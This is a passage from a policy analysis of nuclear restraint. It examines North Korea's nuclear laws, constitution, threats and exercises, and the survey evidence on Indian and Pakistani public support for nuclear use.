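| Disarmament | Promises to work for a world without nuclear weapons | No promise |

Analysts disagree about how much the new law changed. Ankit Panda, in 19FortyFive's *North Korea Showcases to the World Its Dangerous Nuclear Weapons Strategy*, thinks the fundamentals stayed the same, since under both laws the weapons are meant to deter war and repel an invasion. Davenport agrees. *DPRK’s Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy*, from the South Korean diplomatic institute IFANS, treats the new law as a shift from nuclear use as a last resort to first use in a conventional war.

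IFANS overstates the contrast between the 2013 and 2022 laws, because the 2013 law already allowed first use against an American invasion. But Panda and Davenport make too little of the 2022 law's fourth condition, which lets Kim use nuclear weapons to seize the initiative in a war, whoever started it. Cheon had inferred from the 2013 law that North Korea would not use nuclear weapons first even if it launched a surprise invasion of the South, since nobody would have attacked it. The 2022 law allows first use in that case. Pakistan also keeps the option of first use, but every threshold that General Kidwai listed in 2002 was something India would have to do first.

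### Standing orders for a strike on Kim

One clause in the 2022 law covers a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill a country's leaders or cut them off from their forces. If such an attack endangers the nuclear command, a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately", as quoted in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*. Davenport adds that the strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance". "Automatically" could equally mean that officers with standing orders, rather than a machine, would fire the missiles.

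Kim has reason to worry about such an attack. Under its Kill Chain strategy, South Korea would strike first if it believed the North was about to launch. Goswami (2022) notes in *North Korea Nuclear Status Crosses Point of No Return* that the targets could include Kim. Panda reads the automatic clause as a message that killing Kim or severing his communications would not prevent retaliation against South Korea and the United States.

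Jun Bong-geun, a professor at South Korea's diplomatic academy, warns in APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* that North and South Korea's military plans could trigger each other. If North Korea dispersed its missiles as a precaution during an allied exercise, South Korea might see them leaving their bases and prepare its own strike. North Korea might then detect those preparations and conclude that an attack on its leadership was imminent, which would satisfy the second condition for nuclear use even if neither government wanted a war.

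Invented numbers can illustrate how sure Kim would have to be of an attack before it made sense to fire first. Suppose he puts his loss at 100 if he waits and the attack comes, at zero if he waits and no attack comes, and at 90 if he fires first and the United States retaliates. His expected loss from waiting is 100 multiplied by the chance of an attack, so firing first is the better choice only if he is more than 90 percent sure. But if he believed that one small nuclear strike would frighten the allies into stopping, he might put the loss from firing first at only 40, and firing first would be the better choice if he were more than 40 percent sure. The result depends mostly on whether Kim thinks he could survive retaliation for a small strike.

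Standing orders to retaliate could make Kim more patient, because he would not need to fire early for fear of being killed first. But they could also lead to a mistaken launch. The clause applies when the command is "placed in danger", not only when it is destroyed, and a cyberattack or a communications failure in wartime might seem to meet that condition. Kim would then have no chance to hesitate at the last moment, and an officer who thought nuclear use was wrong would have to disobey an order Kim gave months or years before.

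According to Jun, the law also requires the nuclear forces to be ready to launch at any time, which implies a higher state of alert than most countries with small arsenals maintain. Nobody outside North Korea has shown whether its forces meet that requirement, or where they keep their warheads in peacetime.

### A promise that leaves out South Korea

Many accounts suggest that North Korea has not promised to refrain from using nuclear weapons against states that lack them. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Declaratory Policy and Negative Security Assurances* (2025) lists no such promise by North Korea. In 2022, CNN's *North Korea declares itself a nuclear weapons state, in 'irreversible' move* reported that the country's new law had replaced an earlier stance against using nuclear weapons pre-emptively on such states.

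Both laws contain a promise of this kind. In the 2013 law, which Cheon quotes, North Korea promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states or threaten them "unless they join a hostile nuclear weapons state in its invasion and attack". Panda notes that the 2022 law repeats some of North Korea's past assurances, and this one is among them, with its exception. The accounts conflict because the exception removes nearly all the promise's value for South Korea and Japan, the two countries with most reason to want it. Both are American allies and would probably fight beside American forces in any war.

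The exception is also vague. An earlier North Korean promise excluded states acting "in conspiracy with" a nuclear power. Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK and the Warsaw Clause* asked how a state would know whether it was conspiring, and who could be said to be invading whom when the Korean War had never legally ended. If South Korea attacked Kim's command without American help, the promise would seem to protect it, but the second condition for nuclear use would allow a nuclear reply. Kim would probably not check whether Americans had taken part before ordering one.

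The law's promise covers threats as well as use, yet the Arms Control Association notes that North Korea routinely threatens South Korea. Either North Korea regards the South as already taking part in an attack, or it does not take its own law very seriously.

In 1978 the United States made a similar promise, with an exception for attacks by states allied to a nuclear power, according to 38 North's *Negative Security Assurance and Nuclear Diplomacy* (2023). Cheon says North Korea's version emulates the American one. In 2011 North Korea complained at the Conference on Disarmament, the United Nations' negotiating forum in Geneva, that the nuclear powers' assurances were "unilateral, conditional and not legally binding". North Korea's own assurance is also unilateral and conditional, and no other state can enforce it because it rests on a domestic law.

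In January 2016, after its fourth nuclear test, North Korea also pledged not to use nuclear weapons first unless hostile forces "encroach upon its sovereignty". Kim repeated the pledge in 2018. Since Kim decides what counts as encroachment, the pledge ruled out very little, and the 2022 law weakened it further by allowing pre-emption.

These promises are weak evidence of a norm. North Korea's drafters knew what a nuclear power is expected to promise and copied the form, but they gave up nothing by reassuring countries that North Korea has no reason to attack.

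### What Kim wrote into the constitution

North Korea first called itself a "nuclear-armed state" in its constitution in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026). In September 2023 it added to the constitution the policy of building up its nuclear force. In a speech reported by the German broadcaster DW, Kim said this made the policy permanent and that nobody was allowed to "flout" it. The change made the arsenal's existence harder to bargain over but did not change the conditions for using it.

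A further revision became public in May 2026, when South Korea's unification ministry described it. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026), earlier versions gave Kim command of all the armed forces without mentioning nuclear weapons, while Article 89 now explicitly gives him command of the nuclear forces. It also allows him to delegate the authority to use them to a state nuclear command body, the first time North Korea has mentioned delegation.

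The institute thinks Kim may be trying to address the risk that units that survived a first strike might be unable to reach him, as North Korea spreads its weapons over more kinds of launcher, some of them mobile and remote. But the institute doubts that a ruler who insists on absolute control would readily hand over his nuclear authority.

The English text of the new constitution in North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026* has no clause on an automatic nuclear strike, although several news reports said the constitution had one. International Business Times UK's *North Korea Vows Immediate Nuclear Strike On Assassination Of Kim Jong Un* described a constitutional "dead hand" and linked it to the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Babel's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* makes the same mistake in its title, but the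 article correctly places the clause in the nuclear policy law. The clause dates from 2022, so Khamenei's killing cannot explain it, though the killing could have influenced the new provision on delegation.

The revision also removed the goal of reunification and defined South Korea as a neighbouring country. Kim had abandoned reunification in December 2023, when he began to describe the two Koreas as hostile states. A North Korean leader who regarded southerners as compatriots might have had a reason of his own not to use nuclear weapons on them, but perhaps not a strong one, because the North was officially committed to a united nation when it invaded the South in 1950.

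Article 56 calls North Korea a "responsible nuclear-weapon state". The phrase also appeared at a party meeting in March 2013, in the 2016 pledge and in the 2022 law, but its meaning changed. In 2016 a responsible state was one that would not use nuclear weapons first unless others encroached on its sovereignty. The 2022 law, which permits a pre-emptive strike, uses the phrase in a promise not to share nuclear weapons or technology. Davenport points out that North Korea has helped other countries with illicit nuclear work before. The language suggests that Kim cares what other governments think of him, but it is little evidence that he accepts a norm against first use.

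### Warheads and rehearsed strikes

Outside estimates of North Korea's warhead count vary widely. In April 2026 Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, spoke of "a few dozen", according to Gulf Times' *Why North Korea's nuclear arsenal is a growing worry*. Asia Business Daily's *First U.S. President to Publicly Address Issue... Possibility of Including Tactical Nukes* reported that Trump put the number at 57 that summer, close to SIPRI's estimate of 60, up from 50 a year earlier. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) gives a range of 60 to 100. In August South Korea's defence minister cited private estimates of 80 to 120. The highest estimate, 130 to 150, comes from a South Korean analyst in Asia News Network's *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads*, who counts 115 to 131 uranium warheads and 15 to 19 plutonium ones.

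The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The Congressional Research Service cites experts who think North Korea has made enough material for up to 90 warheads but has assembled only about 50. The rest of the difference arises because analysts have to guess how much uranium North Korea has enriched, since it has kept international inspectors out for years. Han thinks North Korea can make material for 7 to 18 more weapons a year. If it started from 60 in 2026 and kept up that pace, it would have between 123 and 222 by 2035.

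A government with ten warheads would have to save them to deter an attack on itself, but one with 150 could be the first to use nuclear weapons, firing several at military targets, and still threaten cities with the rest.

Kim's five-year defence plan of January 2021 called for tactical nuclear weapons, and North Korea later displayed a small warhead that it said would fit at least eight delivery systems. Its short-range missiles can carry nuclear or conventional warheads to anywhere in South Korea. In June 2022 the ruling party approved new duties for front-line troops, which analysts thought probably included plans for battlefield nuclear weapons. Troops who hold such weapons near the border might have to fire them early in a war or lose them. Pakistan faces the same problem with its Nasr missile.

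North Korea has also rehearsed nuclear strikes on South Korea. In October 2022 its state media described two weeks of missile launches as practice for units that would fire tactical nuclear weapons at South Korean airfields, ports and command posts. According to Han, such exercises have since become normal and also cover checking launch orders and handling warheads. They are better evidence than speeches because they take time and fuel and train people to do a particular job. But every nuclear power trains its forces, and exercises can't show whether or when Kim would order a strike.

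On 25 November 2026 Kim toured a weapons research facility and plants that make nuclear material. He wanted the country to concentrate on using its tactical nuclear weapons "across multiple domains for different missions", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *North Korea's Kim calls for wider deployment of tactical nuclear weapons*. Inquisitr's *Kim Jong-un calls for tactical nuclear weapons use 'across multiple domains'* (2026) reports that he called this an "important and urgent task", citing the weapons' value in modern warfare and the country's border with "the most dangerous enemy state", apparently South Korea.

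Kim was more likely asking for more types of nuclear weapons and more units able to deliver them, perhaps on land, at sea and in the air, than calling for the weapons to be fired, as some headlines suggested. Even so, he discussed them as equipment with a range of jobs, and one sign of a working norm is that leaders avoid talking about nuclear weapons as ordinary arms.

### What followed the threats

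North Korea has threatened nuclear war so often that its record is worth checking against what it then did.

In 2013 North Korea made a series of threats after its third nuclear test. On 7 March, as the United Nations Security Council prepared new sanctions, a North Korean spokesman claimed the right to a pre-emptive nuclear strike on the "stronghold" of any invader. By the end of the month North Korea had declared a "state of war" with the South, and Kim Jong Un had put rocket units on standby to hit American bases. American and South Korean officials said that the North had also moved two medium-range missiles to its east coast. It did not fire them, and in early May American officials said the missiles had left their launch site.

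The law of 1 April came during this crisis. Cheon reads it as withdrawing the threat of pre-emption made less than a month before, because the law permitted nuclear use only to repel an attack or retaliate. The annual American and South Korean field exercises ended on 30 April, and North Korean Economy Watch recorded that tension then eased somewhat. North Korea may have calmed down because the exercises that frightened it were over. It may also have planned to stop then, so that it could tell its people it had fended off an invasion.

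The threats of 2017 were more specific. In August, after Trump had promised "fire and fury", North Korea announced a plan to launch four missiles into the sea near Guam, an American island with large military bases. Kim then said he would watch what the Americans did for a little longer, and the launch never took place. But North Korea fired missiles over Japan on 29 August and 15 September, and on 3 September it carried out its sixth and most powerful nuclear test. That month its foreign minister suggested that it might explode a hydrogen bomb over the Pacific, which it has not done.

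The Guam plan and the Pacific explosion were threats of frightening demonstrations, not of nuclear use in war. North Korea carried out the demonstrations it could present as tests. After three tests of intercontinental missiles that year, Panda writes, Kim declared his deterrent complete and turned to diplomacy. In 2018 he announced an end to nuclear testing and had the entrances to two test tunnels blown up. His talks with Trump collapsed in 2019.

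Since 2022 the threats have become less dramatic and part of official policy. In April of that year Kim said that his weapons had two missions, to deter war and to repel an attack if deterrence failed. The law followed in September. Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Specifies 'Nuclear Force' in Constitution* reports that in October 2023 North Korea objected to the arrival of American strategic forces in the South and said its own forces would carry out the mission that the constitution had just given them. South Korea's military answered that nuclear use would mean the end of the regime, and no attack followed.

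North Korea has meanwhile launched many missiles, including some in January, March, April and May 2026, but it has not tested a nuclear device since September 2017. Panda expected a test in the autumn of 2022, and American and South Korean intelligence also thought one was coming soon. The US Defense Intelligence Agency says the test site is ready.

Most of these threats were conditional. North Korea said what it would do if the United States or South Korea invaded, struck its leaders or brought in certain forces, and it addressed those two governments directly. Pakistan's nuclear threats, by contrast, have often been meant to draw the United States in to help. North Korea sometimes moved missiles, but there is no public evidence that it ever took nuclear warheads out of storage to back up a threat.

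In a speech in November 2026, Kim said that North Korea would treat any attempt to deny its nuclear status as "an open declaration of war". Taken literally, this would mean that the United States, South Korea and Japan had already declared war, because they deny that status whenever they call for North Korea's complete denuclearisation, as they had done together that March.

Kim's gravest threats depended on an invasion or an attack on the leadership, and neither has happened. The fact that he has not carried them out therefore does not show that he was bluffing, because a threat that deterred an invasion would leave the same record.

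### Defence, coercion or a plan for early use

The most common explanation of Kim's policy is that he leads a weak state and wants to stay alive. South Korea and the United States have much better conventional forces. In 2013 he told his party that countries in the Balkans and the Middle East had given up their deterrents and then been invaded. American intelligence agencies said in 2025 that he sees nuclear weapons as a "guarantor of regime security". This reading explains why his threats so often coincide with allied exercises, and why so much of the 2022 law concerns attacks on the leadership. It also explains why he would want to sound readier to use nuclear weapons than he is. If his enemies believed he would use them only as a last resort, they might think they could disarm him first.

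Han thinks the policy has moved beyond survival to coercing South Korea and preparing to fight a nuclear war. On this account, North Korea aims its long-range missiles at American cities to make the United States hesitate to defend Seoul. If the United States held back, North Korea could use its short-range nuclear weapons to intimidate the South. The Institute for the Study of War also expects a more secure arsenal to embolden Kim, which is similar to Paul Kapur's argument about Pakistan.

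North Korea's conduct supports this reading less than its arsenal does. Its deadliest attacks on the South in recent decades came in 2010, when the warship *Cheonan* sank and North Korean artillery killed four people on Yeonpyeong island. By then North Korea had carried out only two nuclear tests and had never flown an intercontinental missile. It has not launched an attack on that scale since, though it now has dozens of warheads. South Korea's threats of retaliation after 2010 may have deterred it. Kim may also be waiting for more long-range missiles. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that he had ten or fewer and could have 50 by 2035.

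A third group of analysts takes the law more literally. CSIS thinks it shows an intention to launch a pre-emptive tactical strike on South Korean and American forces, partly to keep the United States from intervening in a war. The rehearsals fit this reading well, because American reinforcements would arrive through South Korea's ports and airfields, the natural targets for a government trying to win before they came. The condition about seizing the initiative is also hard to explain as self-defence. APLN goes further in its comparison and suggests that the fifth condition would allow nuclear use in a purely domestic crisis. The wording is broad enough to allow this, but it is not clear what a government facing a revolt or a famine would use nuclear weapons against.

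Early nuclear use would probably be suicidal, which is the best argument against planning for it. The United States and South Korea promised in 2022 to answer any nuclear attack with an "overwhelming and decisive response". A ruler whose main aim is survival would accept that risk only if he thought he was about to lose everything anyway, which is the situation several of the law's conditions describe. If allied aircraft were bombing command posts in Pyongyang, Kim might be unable to tell a limited operation from an attempt to remove him.

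Deterrence best explains why Kim built the arsenal and when he makes threats, but he could still have a real plan for early use. A state that relies on the threat of first use to prevent an invasion needs missiles, targets and trained crews, or its enemies will not believe it. In peacetime, its government would do nearly the same things whether it expected to carry out the plan or hoped never to. Its intentions would affect its actions only in the first days of a war. Coercion is the explanation least supported by what North Korea has done so far, though Kim will be more able to coerce other states as his long-range force grows.

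### How a norm would show itself

North Korea's non-use of nuclear weapons can be explained without a norm against using them. The country has not fought a war on its own territory since it acquired nuclear weapons. Its troops have fought for Russia against Ukraine, but that war did not threaten the government in Pyongyang. Fear of American retaliation is enough to explain why it has not attacked South Korea or Japan with nuclear weapons. Nobody has published a record of what Kim and his generals say in private about using them.

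Tannenwald advises watching the direction of change, which is public in North Korea's case. Between 2013 and 2022 North Korea dropped its promise to work for disarmament, allowed itself to strike before an attack and added gaining the initiative to its conditions for nuclear use. It has since practised tactical strikes and provided for Kim to delegate his authority. It retained its promise to non-nuclear states and still professes to oppose all forms of war, including nuclear war, according to KCNA's *Law on DPRK's Policy on Nuclear Forces Promulgated* (2022). On balance the changes point away from the taboo, though they could also reflect growing technical ability, since North Korea had little reason to write rules for tactical weapons before it had any.

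North Korea's diplomats know the moral case against nuclear weapons well. In 2011, when the country had already tested two nuclear devices, one diplomat told the United Nations that the existence and use of nuclear weapons were "a constant threat to humankind" and called for a total ban on their use. He was attacking the United States, and he evidently expected the argument to carry weight with his audience. The speech shows awareness of the norm against nuclear use, but a government can hold a rival to a standard it does not accept for itself.

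North Korea's statements to its own people are more informative because they are less aimed at winning foreign approval. If Kim believed that first use was shameful, schoolbooks and party lectures might say so. Cheon instead quotes party language from 2013 that describes the weapons as a national treasure and a lifeline that the nation must never give up. People can be proud that their country has nuclear weapons and still be horrified at the thought of using them, as many in France and Britain are, but the party's language expresses pride with no sign of horror.

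Limits that required Kim to give up a military advantage would be even better evidence. He could repeal the condition about seizing the initiative, keep nuclear warheads away from the short-range missile units, or promise not to use nuclear weapons against South Korea unless it used them first. None of these would be conclusive, because he might lock warheads away from his generals for fear of a coup, or make a promise to win relief from sanctions.

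The strongest evidence would be what Kim Jong-un has said in private. Historians learned much of what they know about his grandfather, Kim Il-sung, from Soviet and East European archives that opened after the Cold War. Chinese and Russian records of talks with Kim Jong-un may one day be as revealing, and so might a senior defector who had attended meetings about nuclear planning. It would mean a good deal if Kim had rejected a nuclear option as disgraceful in front of people he had no need to impress, and less if he had rejected it because the Americans would kill him.

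A small war could test whether the tradition of non-use binds North Korea if the country were losing ground that did not matter to the regime's survival, such as a disputed island. Kim would have tactical weapons available and a military reason to use one. If he held back because he expected the United States to bomb Pyongyang, this would be another case of deterrence, but fear would be a poor explanation if he doubted that Washington would retaliate.

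## What surveys show about public support for nuclear use in India and Pakistan

Pollsters can ask Indians and Pakistanis what they think of nuclear use, whereas nobody outside Kim Jong-un's circle can ask him. Public opinion matters to the norm, even though the public does not control the weapons, because it suggests whether a leader who broke the norm would face disapproval at home.

### Ninety percent in principle, half in a crisis

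In December 2015 two American political scientists, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, ran an internet poll of 1,000 Indians (*Atomic attraction*, Indian Express, 2016). Ninety percent agreed that India "should not use nuclear weapons unless it is attacked first", and the statement made clear that this meant a nuclear attack. The statement was easy to agree with because it was close to India's declared policy.

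The poll then described a hypothetical crisis in which Indian intelligence reports that Lashkar-e-Taiba, the group behind the 2008 Mumbai attacks, has stolen nuclear material and may be building a bomb in a bunker outside Lahore. The prime minister can fire one nuclear missile or several conventional ones. Different groups of respondents saw different versions of the scenario.

| Chance of destroying the bunker (nuclear / conventional) | Pakistani civilians killed (nuclear / conventional) | Preferred the nuclear strike |
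|---|---|---|
| 90% / 90% | 1,000 / 1,000 | 53% |
| 90% / 45% | 1,000 / 1,000 | 72% |
| 90% / 45% | 50,000 / 1,000 | 51% |

The first version is the most revealing because the nuclear weapon neither works better nor kills more civilians than the conventional missiles, so the main difference left is that it is nuclear. Anyone who held the taboo should have picked the conventional missiles, which would do the same job without ending the tradition of non-use, but more than half of respondents did not.

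The 53 percent preference for the nuclear strike is better evidence of a lack of aversion to nuclear weapons than of what Sagan and Valentino call an attraction to them. If respondents had not cared which weapon India used and had picked at random, about half would have chosen the nuclear one. The reasons people gave do show some attraction. Of those who preferred the nuclear strike, 42 percent, or about 22 percent of everyone who saw this version, wanted to send a strong message to Lashkar-e-Taiba and India's other enemies. For them, the shock of a nuclear explosion was a reason to choose it.

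In the last two versions, raising the nuclear death toll from 1,000 to 50,000 cut support by 21 points. The drop suggests an objection to killing civilians, which Goddard and Larkin distinguish from an objection to the weapon itself. At 50,000 deaths, support was still a majority but slightly lower than in the first version, although Tannenwald's Stimson Center essay implies that it rose further.

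If the people who saw the first version were typical of the whole sample, at least 43 percent of them (90 + 53 − 100) endorsed no first use and then chose to violate it. A rule that so many people abandon in the first hard case would do little to restrain a government.

The poll has several weaknesses. It sampled internet users, who were richer and better educated than other Indians. Sagan and Valentino argue that a representative sample would have been even more willing to use nuclear weapons, because educated people tend to be more moderate about force. They did not test this argument. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 333 people and a margin of error of about five points, so neither 53 nor 51 percent is clearly a majority. Some respondents may have doubted that conventional missiles could destroy an underground bunker so reliably. The published scenario does not mention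 retaliation, although the target is in a country with nuclear weapons.

A much larger Indian survey, Verma and Thakkar's *Atomic Aversions in Enduring Rivalries* (2024), did raise retaliation. It asked 12,544 people, chosen to resemble India's population, about using a nuclear bomb against Pakistan after a terrorist attack, and about a 50 percent chance that their own city would be hit in return. It found an aversion to nuclear use. Those who objected on moral grounds tended to be younger, female, educated or Muslim. Others doubted the bomb's military value or worried about Pakistan's response. So some Indians do hold something like the taboo, but much of the contrast with the 2015 poll is probably due to the threat to people's own cities, which is deterrence rather than the taboo.

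### Pakistani opinion after Balakot

Gallup Pakistan, which is unrelated to the American Gallup company, polled Pakistanis in March 2019, just after the Balakot crisis. In a result dated 20 March, 60 percent opposed using nuclear weapons first in a conflict with India, 28 percent supported it, and 12 percent did not know or would not answer. In another, dated 28 March, 44 percent thought Pakistan would use nuclear weapons "if war requires it" and 41 percent thought it would not.

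These results are compatible, because the first question was about what Pakistan should do and the second was about what it would do. The second question also did not specify first use, so someone who expected Pakistan only to retaliate could have answered yes. Still, some of the people who opposed first use may have expected their government to use nuclear weapons first anyway.

Fear alone could explain the 60 percent, without any moral rule. In a Gallup Pakistan poll on 2–5 March, 88 percent expected a nuclear war with India to cause tens of millions of casualties or worse. Gallup Pakistan's *40 Years of Polling on Perceptions on Indo-Pak Relations* (2021) divides this figure into 52 percent who expected tens of millions of casualties and 36 percent who thought both countries would be completely ruined, up from 25 percent in 2014.

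Tannenwald finds the 60 percent remarkable in such a nationalist country and suggests that Pakistani opinion may be shifting. But a single poll cannot show a shift, and Gallup Pakistan's 40-year compilation contains no earlier answers to the question. Pakistan had also just shot down an Indian fighter and returned its pilot, and people who think their side has done well have little reason to want nuclear weapons used. Opinion might be very different if Indian tanks were near Lahore.

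Gallup Pakistan has polled for much longer on whether India would use nuclear weapons in a war. The share answering yes was 64 percent in 1998 (in cities only), 32 percent in 2007, 68 percent in 2013 and 42 percent in 2019. In March 2025 it was 41 percent, with 21 percent answering no and 35 percent unsure, according to Sabah News' *37% Pakistanis believe U.S. would side with India in a war*. Many Pakistanis evidently do not rely on India's restraint. The swings are harder to interpret because, as Gallup Pakistan warns, its samples and wording were not fully consistent over the years.

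### Experiments with an attack on the respondent's own country

In *Public Opinion and Crisis Behavior in a Nuclearized South Asia* (2021), Clary, Lalwani and Siddiqui studied how 1,823 people in Pakistan's Punjab province would want their leaders to respond to an Indian provocation. Tannenwald dates the experiment to early 2018, a year before Balakot. Respondents favoured escalating over de-escalating, and they supported escalation more when a military leader ordered it than when a civilian did. A leader who backed down could limit the loss of public support by stressing the dangers of war, but would still have gained more support by escalating.

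The experiment suggests that public opinion could push Pakistan's leaders to escalate in the early stages of a conflict, bringing them closer to the point where the taboo would matter. It is not direct evidence about the taboo, because it included no questions about nuclear weapons.

*Testing the Firebreak* (Koch, Karl and Wells 2026) put the same scenario to people in both countries. In early 2023, Gallup Pakistan interviewed 2,000 adults at home, and an Indian firm interviewed 4,155 by telephone. In the scenario, the rival attacks a military base in Kashmir, the respondent's army fights back, and the rival then strikes a base in the respondent's homeland. Some respondents were told that this second strike was conventional, and others that it used a low-yield nuclear bomb. The number of people killed was the same in both versions.

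Some respondents could choose only between a conventional reply and a low-yield nuclear one. The table shows the choices of those who could also pick a high-yield nuclear weapon.

| Respondents and attack | Conventional reply | Low-yield nuclear reply | High-yield nuclear reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistanis, after a conventional Indian attack | 51% | 38% | 12% |
| Pakistanis, after a nuclear Indian attack | 24% | 45% | 31% |
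| Indians, after either kind of attack | about 30% | about 40% | 28–32% |

About half of the Pakistanis chose a nuclear reply to a conventional attack, which is first use, compared with the 28 percent who had favoured first use when Gallup Pakistan asked in general terms in 2019. The two surveys differ in other ways, but Sagan and Valentino also found more support for first use in a crisis than in principle in India.

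The Indian responses suggest weaker support for the norm. About two-thirds of Indians chose a nuclear response, and that share changed little depending on whether Pakistan had used a nuclear weapon first. People who accepted the taboo, or even just India's no-first-use pledge, should have treated those two situations very differently. Koch told a Stanford audience that few Indians mentioned the pledge when explaining their choice, though many expressed restraint in general terms, according to The Stanford Daily's *Scholar illuminates nuclear arms perceptions at CISAC talk* (2026).

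Many people who chose the low-yield weapon said they wanted to spare civilians. That moral rule still permits using a small nuclear weapon against soldiers, so it could justify using Pakistan's Nasr missile.

Vivid details about fire and radiation had a small effect. Among Indians who heard about a conventional attack, the details raised support for a conventional reply by about five percentage points, while Pakistani answers did not change in the same way. The details mattered more among people who felt far warmer towards their compatriots than towards the rival's citizens. These people were 10 or 11 points more likely than others to choose the high-yield weapon when they were not given the details, but the difference disappeared when they were. Some of the public's willingness to use nuclear weapons may therefore come from not having thought about what the weapons do.

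These percentages cover only people who correctly remembered which kind of weapon the rival had used, and Pakistanis who heard about a conventional attack often remembered it as nuclear. The main findings were similar in the full sample. Koch also said that a notable number of participants were confused about the technical terms. All participants had to choose some kind of strike, so the experiment measured which weapon they preferred, not whether they wanted to retaliate.

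### Polls since May 2025

Gallup Pakistan polled Pakistanis during a real crisis, the May 2025 conflict with India, and again just after it. During the fighting, 72 percent supported peace and 27 percent supported a powerful counterattack if India struck again, according to ARY News' *Gallup survey* (2025). The Standard's *Majority of Pakistanis Believe Ceasefire Was Good Decision* reports that 91 percent approved of the ceasefire in a second poll of more than 750 people, conducted between 12 and 18 May. But 96 percent also thought Pakistan had won, and people are more likely to welcome a ceasefire when they think their side has won.

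Pew Research Center's *India and Pakistan* reports on interviews with 3,566 Indians and 1,039 Pakistanis between February and May 2026. Large majorities in both countries disliked the other, and 54 percent of Indians and 43 percent of Pakistanis named it their greatest threat.

None of these results concerns nuclear use. The best evidence on that subject dates from before Indian missiles hit Pakistani air bases, so it cannot show whether the conflict made people more afraid of nuclear war or more confident that the two countries could fight without one.

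### Whether older nuclear states differ

Daryl Press, Sagan and Valentino had earlier tested the bunker scenario on Americans, with al-Qaeda building a bomb in Syria. When nuclear and conventional strikes were equally effective, 18.9 percent preferred the nuclear strike, compared with 53 percent in India. That 34-point gap is far too large to be sampling error, although Tannenwald writes that the Indian public is no different from the American public in this respect.

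The difference may still reflect how close the danger was to Indians rather than how strongly people hold the norm. Lahore is near the Indian border, and Lashkar-e-Taiba had killed people in Mumbai seven years before the poll, whereas Syria is a long way from the United States.

Americans are also more willing to use a nuclear weapon when it offers some advantage. Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* reports that only 46 percent of Americans in a 2015 poll thought the atomic bombing of Japan had been right. Sagan and Valentino then gave Americans a modern version of President Truman's choice, with Iran as the enemy. About half were willing to use nuclear weapons, according to Koch, Karl and Wells' review of earlier work. The same review finds that in studies across several democracies, a majority of respondents, or close to it, would use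 nuclear weapons against a terrorist base. One of those studies, by Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino, covered the United States, Britain, France and Israel.

Koch, Karl and Wells also review a separate set of studies in which the enemy had nuclear weapons, and substantially fewer people were willing to use nuclear weapons in those studies. Indians and Pakistanis in the 2023 experiment did not show that caution, although both faced a nuclear-armed enemy. Koch's team ran a similar experiment in the United States and Britain, in which Russia struck a NATO air base in the Baltic region. Respondents there were more restrained than those in South Asia. Koch thinks Americans and Britons may not see an attack on Latvia as a threat to a vital interest, and may trust their conventional forces to deal with it.

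*Low-Yield Nuclear Weapons and Crisis Dynamics* (Koch 2026) reports that in all four countries, more people preferred low-yield than high-yield retaliation. In three of the four, people were more willing to use nuclear weapons if the enemy had used them first. The exception appears to be India, the only one of the four with a no-first-use pledge.

On the available evidence, Indians and Pakistanis are more willing than Americans or Britons to support nuclear use. The surveys cannot show that this is because their countries armed later, since Indians and Pakistanis also live next to the enemy in the scenario, which could explain the difference too. The older nuclear states also have no strong public taboo that India and Pakistan could have missed by arming later. In both groups, many people support restraint but abandon it when someone describes a threat that frightens them.

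Foreign opinion may also be a weaker check. The MIT Press Reader's *What Public Opinion Says About the Use of Nuclear Weapons* describes research by Schwartz (2024) which found that the American public is fairly supportive of nuclear use even by another country. If so, an Indian or Pakistani leader worried about his country's reputation would have less to fear from American voters than from American officials.

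### How much the public's view would count

People answering a questionnaire know that nobody will die, and they have only a few minutes to think about something they may never have considered. They might be more cautious or angrier in a real crisis. Sagan and Valentino accept that their polls cannot predict what Indian leaders would do.

Public opinion matters in India at least at elections, and Modi evidently expected his nuclear boasts in 2019 to appeal to voters. The Stimson Center's *Confidence and Nationalism in Modi's India* (2022) found overwhelming nationalism and support for a large nuclear arsenal. An Indian prime minister who wanted to keep the no-first-use pledge in a crisis might therefore have to resist public pressure.

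In Pakistan the army controls the weapons, so the public's 60 percent opposition to first use does not directly restrain anyone. Koch, Karl and Wells reply that army officers also pay attention to public opinion, especially about India. But public opinion seems more likely to give the generals latitude than to restrain them. Pakistanis in the 2018 experiment were more supportive of escalation when a military leader ordered it, and in May 2025, 93 percent said their opinion of the armed forces had improved.

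North Korea offers no comparable evidence. Its government does not let independent pollsters ask such questions, and if it did, North Koreans would have good reason to give the official answer. Researchers could question people who have left the country, but they are not typical of those who stayed. Kim would also not need the approval of either group to use nuclear weapons.

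## What the cases share and where they differ

Surveys suggest that voters in India and Pakistan would do little to stop a nuclear strike, so something else must explain the restraint since 1998. The table compares the evidence from the six India–Pakistan crises and from North Korea. It includes Mumbai in 2008 and Uri in 2016 because leaving out the quieter crises would distort any count.

| Case | Closeness to defeat | Nuclear signals | Moral or reputational concern | Fear of retaliation | Third-party pressure |
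|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kargil, 1999 | Pakistan lost heights on India's side of the LoC | Verbal hints; disputed reports of preparations | Malik's private letter; India's concern for world opinion | Vajpayee reportedly feared a nuclear strike | Strong, mainly on Pakistan |
| Stand-off, 2001–02 | No war | Threats and missile tests | Musharraf accepted Powell's appeal to the record since 1945 | Musharraf said it held him back | Strong, on both |
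| Mumbai, 2008 | No fighting between the armies | None | Pakistan worried about looking reckless | Probably helped to restrain India | Strong, on both |
| Uri, 2016 | One Indian raid, which Pakistan denied | A Pakistani minister's remark about tactical weapons | Little evidence | Little evidence | Weak |
| Balakot, 2019 | Air strikes did little damage | Pakistan's NCA met; India deployed nuclear-powered submarines | Indians criticised Modi's boasts; Pakistan presented itself as responsible | Likely, but with little direct testimony | Late, then strong |
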